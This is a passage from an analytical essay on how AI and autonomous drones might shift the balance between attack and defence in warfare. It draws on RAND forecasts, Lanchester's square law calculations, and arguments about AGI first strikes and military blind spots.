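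Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the American military to assume that most future operations will take place where connections are poor or absent. A drone with enough AI on board to recognise a lorry or locomotive could finish its attack even after jamming had cut its link. If such drones became cheap and reliable, jamming would no longer protect either side's transport.

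That could weaken one of the defender's main advantages, the safety of the railways behind its own front. It would also threaten an invader's lorries on the few roads through captured country. The side with fewer routes would probably suffer more, as the Russians have at the crossings into Crimea. Armies may take some time to adopt the technology. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks that slow the adoption of AI.

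### Forecasts about attack and defence

RAND, an American research organisation, has published some of the most detailed forecasts of how AI might change warfare. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette et al. (2026) expect AI to favour large numbers of cheap weapons, deception, local initiative and resistance to cyber attack. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* summarises the report's calculation about numbers, in which 950 simple drones fight 300 advanced autonomous fighters that destroy nine enemies for every fighter lost.

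The report uses Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War in which a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones have 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

The same law shows why reserves need to arrive together. If the drones came in two equal groups, one after the other, each group would have a strength of only 475², or about 226,000. The fighters would defeat both and have about 200 aircraft left. An attacker who chooses the moment can have all its forces in place at the start, while the defender has to bring its own from elsewhere. Cheap autonomous weapons could therefore favour the attacker on the first day and the defender later, much as fresh troops did on the Western Front. The model assumes that every aircraft can engage every enemy, which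 is less realistic for troops and vehicles on a few roads.

Burdette and co-authors also doubt that better sensors will make armies easy to find. They expect "fog of war machines", AI systems that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. As the number of reports from different sensors grows, combining them exactly also becomes very hard, so more computing power does not guarantee a timely answer. Deception could protect a defender's reserves as they move, but it could equally hide an attacker's preparations, as British secrecy did before Amiens in August 1918.

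Another RAND analyst, Jim Mitre, has warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work, could give an advantage to whoever strikes first. Mitre's testimony to the US Senate in March 2025, published as RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, raised the possibility that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", for example one that exploited weaknesses in an enemy's cyber defences so well that a single first strike would succeed. Such a cyber attack could also disrupt a defender's railways and fuel supply without any aircraft getting through, but an invader would still have to move its own troops forward.

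In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let one country reliably destroy another's nuclear forces in a first strike. The attacker could not test such a complex operation beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably or keep other ways of delivering them. Even a much stronger country could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The argument is weaker for ordinary armies, which may not be able to stop an attack with the few brigades that survive a first strike, whereas a few nuclear missiles may be enough to deter one.

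Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that a military AGI would have blind spots that a determined enemy could exploit. Its main example is the German victory in 1940, which carried enormous risks and relied on misleading the Allies about where the main attack would come. An attacker who trusted AI to find every reserve could run into troops it had missed, and a defender who trusted it to predict the attack could send reserves to the wrong place, as the Allies did in 1940.
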